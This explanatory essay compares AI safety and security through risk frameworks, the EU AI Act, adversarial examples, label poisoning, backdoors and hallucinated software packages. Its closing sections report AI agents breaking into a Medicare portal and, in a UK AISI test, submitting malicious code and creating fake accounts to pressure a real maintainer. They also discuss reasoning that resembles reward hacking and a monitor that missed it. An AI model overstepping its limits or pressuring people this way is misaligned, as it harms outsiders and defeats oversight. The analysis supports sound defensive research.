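*AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) adds that safety engineers can often estimate accident rates from past data, while security engineers have to plan for the worst case.

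Suppose a chatbot has two faults. Fault A affects one ordinary request in 1,000, and nobody can trigger it on purpose. Fault B affects one in a million, but an attacker who knows about it can trigger it every time.

| | Failures from fault A | Failures from fault B |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 ordinary requests | 1,000 | 1 |
| The same, plus 10,000 requests from an attacker | 1,000 | 10,001 |

A team will fix A first if it considers only accidents, and B first if it considers only attackers. Making B ten times rarer in ordinary use would hardly help against an attacker, who could still trigger it. Vassilev and colleagues cite a similar theoretical result that if a language model has any chance of an unwanted behaviour, some prompt will bring it out.

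However, accident rates are less stable than this contrast suggests, as the veterans' risk score showed during the pandemic. Qi and colleagues concede that rare surprises can still occur.

Judging a remedy separately against accidents and attacks can also give a fairer picture of its value. Qi and colleagues argue that safety training reduces accidental harm from chatbots, even though attackers can get round it and critics sometimes conclude that it is useless. They cite similar research on images, in which a defence that attackers had defeated still made a model more reliable on photos with ordinary corruption. A company that considered only determined attackers might discard such an easy improvement.

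### The case against separating them

The main practical objection to separating failures with an attacker from those without one is that each kind can cause the other. A hacker who takes over a car can make it crash. Conversely, Lin and colleagues note that attackers can exploit a model's predictable biases to spread disinformation.

The remedies can also conflict. *Adversarial training*, which teaches a model to resist doctored inputs, can make it less accurate or less fair on ordinary ones. Explaining how a model works helps its developers find mistakes but can help attackers find weaknesses. If separate teams make these decisions, the security team may lower accuracy for a minority without the safety team noticing.

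Separate fields can also leave gaps. Qi and colleagues mention an American research programme on safe learning systems that explicitly excluded work on defending them against adversaries. The subject was still covered, but only because another agency funded such defences.

Merging safety and security under one name doesn't reliably close the gaps either. The US Food and Drug Administration already had a risk management framework for medical devices, but it still had to issue guidance in 2014 to make sure manufacturers considered cybersecurity. Qi and colleagues also counted words in Meta's report on its Llama 2 model and found "safety" 299 times and "security" five times. The medical device example is more convincing than this count, which is weak evidence because a developer can discuss attacks under the heading of safety.

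Both papers recommend managing safety and security together. The definitions and methods would stay distinct, but the people who decide whether to release a system would consider both. This seems reasonable because an average error rate and a worst-case attack need different tests, and a company can run both before it decides.

Fairness and evaluation problems are harder to classify as safety or security. Lin and colleagues include bias in safety, while Qi and colleagues describe fairness as the work of a community that may have developed separately, and refer readers elsewhere for it. A leaky test is even harder to classify because it does no harm by itself and needs no attacker, but can hide either a safety or a security failure.

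The classification can also affect who is liable for the harm. Qi and colleagues write that an American court might hold a company liable if it releases a model with no safeguards and the model causes harm. But if the company followed best practice and a user deliberately bypassed its safeguards, a court might decide that the company didn't cause the harm. A company could therefore benefit from describing an accident as an attack. Qi and colleagues stress that this area of law is unsettled.

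Chinese and Russian each have one word for both safety and security, which complicates international agreements. In past talks on nuclear weapons, American officials often found it easier to share safety techniques than security information, which could expose weaknesses in their own systems. AI negotiators who agree to cooperate on "safety" might find that they had agreed to different things.

### Counting risks by intent

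In the database by Slattery and colleagues, 35% of the risks are intentional and 35% are unintentional. The database covers more than safety and security, and its 2026 version has 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks.

The shares count mentions, so a disaster that has never happened can count for more than a mistake that happens every day if more frameworks mention it. Slattery and colleagues didn't record how likely or severe each risk is, so a manager couldn't use the 35% to decide how to split a budget between accidents and attacks.

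The database divides risks into 24 subdomains, and the average framework covers only eight of them. Sorting the risks involves judgement. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that having two people code every risk independently would have reduced the chance of errors, and that they haven't formally tested whether outsiders would sort the risks the same way.

The database classifies any *expected* outcome of pursuing a goal as intentional. The racial gap in the health software could therefore have changed from unintentional to intentional once the manufacturer knew about it, even if the software stayed the same.

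The database also records when each risk occurs, with 13% occurring before deployment and 62% afterwards. These figures are consistent with the evidence that most accidents begin while people are building and testing a model, because a flaw can enter with the training data and do no harm until a hospital uses the model. The timing of the harm is therefore a poor guide to when someone could have prevented it.

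### The European Union's AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act covers both accidents and attacks. It applies to *high-risk* systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a welfare payment. These systems must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and their instructions must state how accurate they are. Inaccuracy is therefore one of the article's main subjects, whereas NIST gives it as an example of what is out of scope. The table compares the article's provisions as the EU adopted them in 2024.

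| | Accidents | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Errors, faults or inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings | Unauthorised people who exploit its vulnerabilities |
| What the system must be | "As resilient as possible" | Resilient |
| Examples of measures | Backups and fail-safe plans | Ways to prevent, detect and respond to attacks |
| Specific problems | Feedback loops from biased outputs | Poisoned data or models, doctored inputs, breaches of confidentiality |

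The provision on feedback loops applies to systems that continue to learn after they go on the market. Developers must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. Predictive policing software that updates itself from new arrests would be a clear case. It is less clear whether the provision covers a fixed model whose decisions end up in the records used to train its replacement.

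Another article requires developers to examine their original data for biases that could lead to discrimination. The Act sets no minimum accuracy and doesn't specify which measure of fairness to use, so a developer in Amsterdam's position would still have to decide which gap between groups to close.

These requirements do not apply yet. National Law Review reports that an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July 2026, less than a week before the rules for many high-risk systems were due to start. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates. Stand-alone systems, such as those used in employment, education or access to essential services, have until 2 December 2027. Systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, have until 2 August 2028. The delay applies equally to the requirements on accidents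 and those on attacks.

The amendment may also make some biases easier to find, because it extends the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Developers can't compare error rates between ethnic groups unless they know or can estimate each person's group, and European privacy law restricts the use of that information.

### Official guidance and lists of vulnerabilities

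Some security guidance covers accidents without giving them a separate heading. In May 2025, the US agencies CISA and NSA and their partners published *AI Data Security*, a guide to protecting the data that AI systems learn from and use. It covers risks in the data supply chain, maliciously modified data, and *data drift*, another name for distribution shift. For drift, it recommends monitoring the system's inputs and outputs and retraining the system when necessary. It discusses statistical bias under maliciously modified data, although a sample can easily be unrepresentative without malice.

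Including these failures in a security guide has a practical advantage, because a security team that already monitors incoming data for tampering can use many of the same tools to watch for drift. But monitoring inputs won't reveal labels that were wrong from the start, and a team that classifies bias under malicious changes may look for an attacker before it examines how the organisation collected its data.

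Two widely used lists differ in whether they cover failures without an attacker. MITRE ATLAS catalogues methods for attacking AI systems. According to Microsoft, it grew out of a 2020 project to record security failures, so an accident belongs there only if an attacker can exploit it. OWASP, a software security non-profit, lists the ten main risks for applications built on language models. The 2025 edition is mostly about attacks, but it also includes "misinformation", which covers hallucinations, and "excessive agency", which means giving a model more power to act than it needs. Limiting that power reduces the damage whether the model makes a mistake or follows an attacker's instructions.

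### Bug bounties for biased or false answers

Companies commonly pay outsiders to report security flaws through *bug bounty* programmes. These programmes have usually been poorly suited to false or biased answers. When OpenAI started its programme in 2023, it offered rewards for flaws such as a way to read other users' conversations, but excluded problems with the content of a model's answers, such as an invented court case, unless they also affected security.

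Besides cost, a practical reason for this is that the company can usually reproduce and repair a security flaw, whereas a bias is often a difference in rates, which no single answer can prove. In the hiring audit, for example, GPT-3.5 accepted only the White applicant in 4.0% of pairs and only the Black applicant in 1.8%. An outsider who tested 100 pairs would expect about four of the first kind and two of the second, which could easily be chance. They would need about 500 pairs to have even a 50% chance of a statistically significant result. Even if the company confirmed the report, it would have no faulty line of code to correct.

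A bounty designed for these failures can work better. In 2021, Twitter ran a contest for people who could show harmful bias in the program that cropped its users' photos. The winning entrant altered artificial faces step by step and found that the program favoured faces that looked younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned. Twitter could repeat this experiment, so the entry offered more than a single embarrassing photo.

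### What practitioners worry about

Surveys give different impressions of what worries practitioners because they cover different topics. *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), another project led by Siva Kumar, reports interviews with 28 organisations about attacks. Of these, 25 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. The interviews, which predate chatbots such as ChatGPT, were about security, so they can't show whether the organisations worried more about attacks than about accidents.

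In McKinsey's 2025 survey *The State of AI*, which covered harmful consequences of every kind, nearly a third of respondents said their organisation had experienced some from inaccurate AI output. This suggests that ordinary mistakes are common in business, but attacks may be underreported because a successful one can go unnoticed, while customers and staff often complain about wrong answers. Respondents also reported whether harm had occurred, but not how severe it was, so a misquoted price could count the same as a serious medical error.

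## Where accidents and attacks share a cause

Lin and colleagues distinguish safety from security by whether somebody meant to cause harm. Intent is often clear, but knowing it is little help in finding where the fault came from. Many attacks exploit a weakness that already existed, and the same weakness causes accidents when nobody is attacking.

### Chance samples errors, an adversary searches for them

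Suppose a model fails on one input in 10,000. A random use then fails 0.01% of the time, and most people will never notice the fault. Someone who tries 50,000 random inputs finds at least one failure with probability

1 − 0.9999^50,000 ≈ 99.3%

and can then use that input as often as they like.

Finding a failure by trying inputs at random can take far more attempts than a search guided by the model's output. Suppose an input has 20 settings, each on or off, and only one of the 1,048,576 combinations makes the model fail. Trying them in random order takes about 524,000 attempts on average. But if the model also gives a confidence score that drops a little with each setting that matches the failing combination, an attacker can test the settings separately and needs only about 20 attempts.

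The difference between finding a fault by chance and searching for it matters less for a popular system. In a service that handles a million requests a day, the one-in-10,000 fault occurs about 100 times a day without any attacker. If a user who encounters it posts the result online, an attacker doesn't need to search for it.

Lin and colleagues' example of Alice and Bob involves the same difference. Anyone can calculate a checksum, so it protects against noise but not against an attacker. A *keyed authentication code* also depends on a secret key that Alice and Bob share. An attacker without the key can't do better than guess at random. If the code has 32 bits, each guess succeeds about once in 4.3 billion times, and a million guesses have about a 0.02% chance of success. The code therefore protects against attackers about as well as the checksum protects against noise.

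Machine learning has no good equivalent of a cryptographic key. A company can keep its model's parameters secret, but every answer the model gives reveals something about where its errors are. Researchers used such answers to copy a credit risk model with 1,150 ordinary queries.

### Which attackers are realistic

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has designed to make a model fail. Much of the early research was about photographs with changes too small for people to see. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) objected that most papers on defences studied abstract games that did not correspond to any specific security problem.

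A spammer can use any message that gets through the filter and sells something, so the message doesn't need to look almost identical to an earlier one. If a filter misses 1% of ordinary spam, a spammer who writes 100 different advertisements can expect one to get through, and can then send that one to everybody. The weakness is an ordinary test error. Reducing the error rate to 0.1% would force the spammer to write about 1,000 advertisements, so improving accuracy also improves security here, though not by much.

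Gilmer and colleagues want researchers who study an attack for security reasons to give at least one convincing example of a system that might face it. They accept that researchers should also prepare for future threats, but would give priority to real situations. However, a list of plausible attackers can go out of date. In 2018, hardly anyone would have included a software agent that breaks into a government website while doing research.

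### Errors under noise and adversarial examples

Ford and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argued that tiny adversarial changes and mistakes on grainy photographs have the same cause. Think of a photograph as a point in a space with one dimension for each colour value. Somewhere in that space is a boundary beyond which the model gives a wrong answer. Suppose the boundary is flat and lies at a distance d from the photograph. If random noise with standard deviation σ changes every colour value, the share of noisy copies that the model gets wrong is

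μ = Φ(−d/σ)

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve below x. An error rate of 1% therefore means that the boundary is only 2.33σ away.

The noise moves the photograph much further than that. A small colour photo of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so noise moves it by about σ√3,072, or 55σ. Almost all of that movement is parallel to the boundary. An attacker can move the photo straight towards the boundary, so the change needed is 24 times smaller.

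| Error rate under noise | Distance to the nearest error | How many times larger typical noise is |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.28σ | 43 |
| 1% | 2.33σ | 24 |
| One in a billion | 6.00σ | 9 |

Reducing a model's error rate on noisy inputs from 1% to one in a billion makes accidents ten million times rarer but moves the nearest error only 2.6 times further from the original input. A developer might then reasonably consider the noise problem solved, but an attacker could still fool the model with a change much smaller than the noise.

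Real boundaries are curved, but Ford and colleagues found that the nearest errors in trained networks were roughly as close as this simple calculation predicts. Even in networks trained on noisy images, they found many errors around most of the test images, so a few difficult photographs could not explain the problem.

Later work by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, partly supports the connection and builds a defence on it. Their system classifies many noisy copies of an image and gives the most common answer. If a share p of all possible noisy copies would get that answer, no change smaller than σΦ⁻¹(p) can alter the result, whatever the shape of the boundary. For p = 99%, the limit is again 2.33σ. Good performance under random noise can therefore guarantee protection against an attacker who makes only small changes.

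Other results suggest that the connection does not extend to every kind of everyday disturbance. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin and colleagues (2019) trained networks on noisy or adversarial images, which made them better at handling fine-grained disturbances such as noise but worse at handling fog and changes in contrast. Preparing a self-driving car's vision system for an attack therefore may not prepare it for bad weather.

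Ilyas and colleagues (2019) offer a rival explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They altered images to fool one network, then trained a new network on them, using the first network's wrong answers as labels. The new network still did well on ordinary photographs with correct labels, so the alterations must have contained patterns that help to predict the right answer, although people don't notice them. On this account, an adversarial example exploits something like a shortcut. The two explanations differ about what goes wrong in training, but in both the weakness exists before anyone attacks.

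### Wrong labels, by mistake or on purpose

Suppose a tired employee enters 26 wrong labels in a training set. If a saboteur had entered the same 26, training would produce the same model, because the loss does not depend on who entered a label or why. Testing the finished model therefore cannot reveal whether the errors were accidental or deliberate.

The distribution of wrong labels may hint at whether they were accidental or deliberate. Suppose the training set has 10,000 computer files, 50 of them from one small software company, and the model classifies each company's files by their majority label. If a careless labeller gets 1% of all labels wrong at random, those 50 files will usually contain at most one wrong label, which does no harm. A saboteur who mislabels 26 of the 50 reverses the majority by corrupting only 0.26% of the data. But a labeller who misunderstood the instructions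 might also mislabel every file from that company, so concentrated errors don't prove sabotage.

A routine quality check would probably not settle the matter. Someone who rechecks a random sample of 400 labels has a 35% chance of finding none of the 26 errors. On average they would find one, which would make the labeling look excellent.

Accidental and deliberate mislabelling need different investigations even when they do the same damage. If the labels were wrong by mistake, the team can clarify the instructions and relabel similar files. If it may have been sabotage, the team also needs to preserve the logs as evidence and find out which account entered the labels, what else that account changed and who would benefit. Relabelling permanently fixes an accident, but a saboteur who still has access can return with a less obvious pattern.

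A *backdoor* is a shortcut that an attacker creates on purpose, for instance by adding a small mark to training images of one class. A model learns this cue in the same way that the X-ray models learned to look for chest drains, but the attacker knows the cue in advance and can produce it at will.

### One error in two different uses

Whether an error breaches security can depend entirely on what people use the model for. Suppose the pattern on a hat makes an image model mistake the wearer for somebody else. If the model controls the lock on a laboratory door, the mistake can let a stranger in, which is a security problem even if the wearer simply liked the hat. If the model sorts a family's holiday photos, the same mistake puts a picture in the wrong album, and there is little to protect even if a cousin wore the hat to cause the mistake.

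A threat model can capture this difference because it begins with what needs protecting, whereas a list of model errors would show the same error in both cases. In 2019, NIST published a draft vocabulary for attacks, Tabassi, Burns and colleagues' *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning*. The Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University responded in *Comments on NIST IR 8269* that resilient machine learning requires good data science, software engineering and cybersecurity. A data scientist can measure how often the hat fools the model, but it takes someone who knows about the door to judge whether that matters.

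### Invented software packages

Programmers rarely write all their code themselves, so they install *packages*, ready-made pieces of software that a computer downloads by name from a public registry. Language models that write code sometimes recommend packages that don't exist, a form of hallucination. Installing one normally fails, and the programmer loses a few minutes.

Anybody can register an unused package name. *PackMonitor* (2026) warns that criminals can find out which package names popular models often invent, then register those names for packages that contain harmful code. A programmer who follows the model's advice will then install that code. The model's mistake is unintentional, but it makes the attack possible.

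In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen and colleagues (2025) measured how often models recommend software packages that do not exist. They tested 16 models on about 40,000 programming questions and collected more than a million package recommendations. At least 5.2% of the packages recommended by commercial models and 21.7% of those recommended by open models did not exist. When the researchers repeated prompts that had produced an invented name, 43% of those names appeared in all ten repetitions.

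Repetition matters more to a criminal than the overall error rate does. Suppose two models each give 100,000 answers, and 5% of each model's answers contain an invented package. The first model never invents the same name twice, while the second gives one name 1,000 times. A criminal who registers a single name can reach at most one user of the first model but up to 1,000 users of the second.

The problem persists, at least in small models. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that 24.7% of the Python packages recommended by eight models did not exist. Looking up relevant documents before answering cut the rate to 11.5%, but several other methods raised it. One small model invented 48% of the names it gave, so these figures are weak evidence about the best current models. The paper also corrects a measurement error. Python's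 built-in modules don't appear in the package registry, and counting them as inventions would raise the reported rate to 32.3%.

Checking whether a recommended package exists catches a name the model invented, but only until a criminal registers it. *Importing Phantoms* (Krishna et al., 2025) avoids this problem by also counting a package as a hallucination if somebody first registered it after the model's *knowledge cutoff*, the date at which its training data end. The model can't have learned about such a package. A similar rule could protect programmers, but it would delay their use of legitimate new packages.

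In a 2024 experiment, the security researcher Bar Lanyado registered a harmless, empty package under a name that chatbots had invented. It had more than 30,000 downloads in three months, which shows that an invented name can attract real traffic. Automatic systems that copy the registry can add to such a count, so it doesn't measure how many people followed a chatbot's advice.

### Agents that break in without a human attacker

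When a model invents a software package, a criminal still has to exploit the accident. In two incidents in 2026, AI agents carried out the intrusions themselves, and no person is known to have told them to.

The first involved Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from documents released to the country's parliament. An internal OpenAI agent was assigned to research medical spending. On 19 June, after failing to get non-public data from another government body, it broke into a portal for Medicare statistics and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, that it had found no evidence of access to patient records, personal information or passwords.

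OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. It notified Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, in an email about a "security vulnerability". The agency's staff noticed the email a day later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. They had to verify and fix it as they would have after a criminal attack.

OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) acknowledges that a model accessed Australian government websites without authorisation during internal training and evaluation. The model lacked the safeguards that OpenAI applies to public products, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026). The missing safeguards may explain why nothing stopped the model, but not why it tried to break in.

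More evidence is available about the second incident, the July test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people. The agents had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

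In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs, or 21%. That rate is a poor basis for a forecast because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages and reusable accounts, and later agents found and used them.

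### Three explanations

The first explanation is a badly designed test. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters against misuse. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task appear impossible within the rules, and nobody had told the agent to leave outsiders alone. Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, wrote that AISI had "accidentally attacked other companies", wording that treats the institute as responsible and the model as its tool. Anthropic has described four similar incidents in which Claude was told during an evaluation that it had no internet access, although a configuration mistake had connected it. But AISI notes that in some runs the agent had all the instructions it needed to solve the task properly and still exceeded its limits.

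Mythos 5 may instead have sincerely mistaken its targets for part of the simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues tested this by replaying the incident with simulated tools. On long tasks, a model works from a summary of its earlier steps, and the researchers added up to 16 clarifications to that summary, for example that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. With all 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued the attack in only three of 25.

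Missing information therefore explains little of the behaviour, while a missing prohibition may explain much of it. Kouremetis's experiments on cheating also found that explicit prohibitions help a great deal without solving the problem. (With only 25 runs, the true rate after the prohibition could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.)

Järviniemi and colleagues also identified 15 types of invalid argument in the model's reasoning, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For instance, the model often concluded that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers use. A model that was merely bad at judging the evidence should sometimes have made the opposite mistake.

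They call this "motivated reasoning" and suggest a third explanation, that training favoured models whose conclusions let them finish their tasks. This would resemble reward hacking, since a grader that checks only whether the task was finished would reward a false conclusion that let the model finish it. The evidence is indirect, because the researchers had no access to details of the training. It is also harder to interpret because the replays really were simulations, so a model was right to doubt that they were real.

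In a further test with 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider in 60% of runs. The rate was 32% for GPT-6 Astra, 8% for Claude Opus 4.8, 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and at most 1% for four other models. The behaviour is therefore not peculiar to one model or one test, but the rates are hard to compare because GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results from its tools were fabricated. Anthropic's later models attacked much less often than Mythos 5, but they also suspected more often that their behaviour was being tested, so the improvement may not carry over to real use.

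| Explanation | What it doesn't explain | What a threat model should include |
|---|---|---|
| The test was badly designed | Attacks in runs with correct instructions | The test itself as a danger to outsiders |
| The model mistook real people for simulated ones | Attacks after 16 clarifications | Wrong judgements by the model about what is real |
| Training favoured finishing the task | Why some models attacked far less than others | The agent as a party that may look for ways round its limits |

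All three may have contributed, but a developer can act without settling the question. AISI (2026) concludes that test environments must prevent harm regardless of how the model behaves. That means restricting internet access even for a model that seems well behaved. The restriction makes the test less realistic, since a human attacker would have internet access.

Looking for malicious intent would be a weaker defence than checking what an agent does to outside systems, which would not depend on the agent's reasoning. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs in the replays contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people. Järviniemi and colleagues also cite an earlier incident in which Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning made its actions look justified.

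Neither agent is an adversary in NIST's sense. This makes no difference to the maintainer of an open-source project, because the same careful review stops malicious code from a criminal or an agent. It does matter after the incident, because the police can arrest a criminal, while a developer can retrain an agent, withdraw it and search the records of its other runs for similar behaviour.
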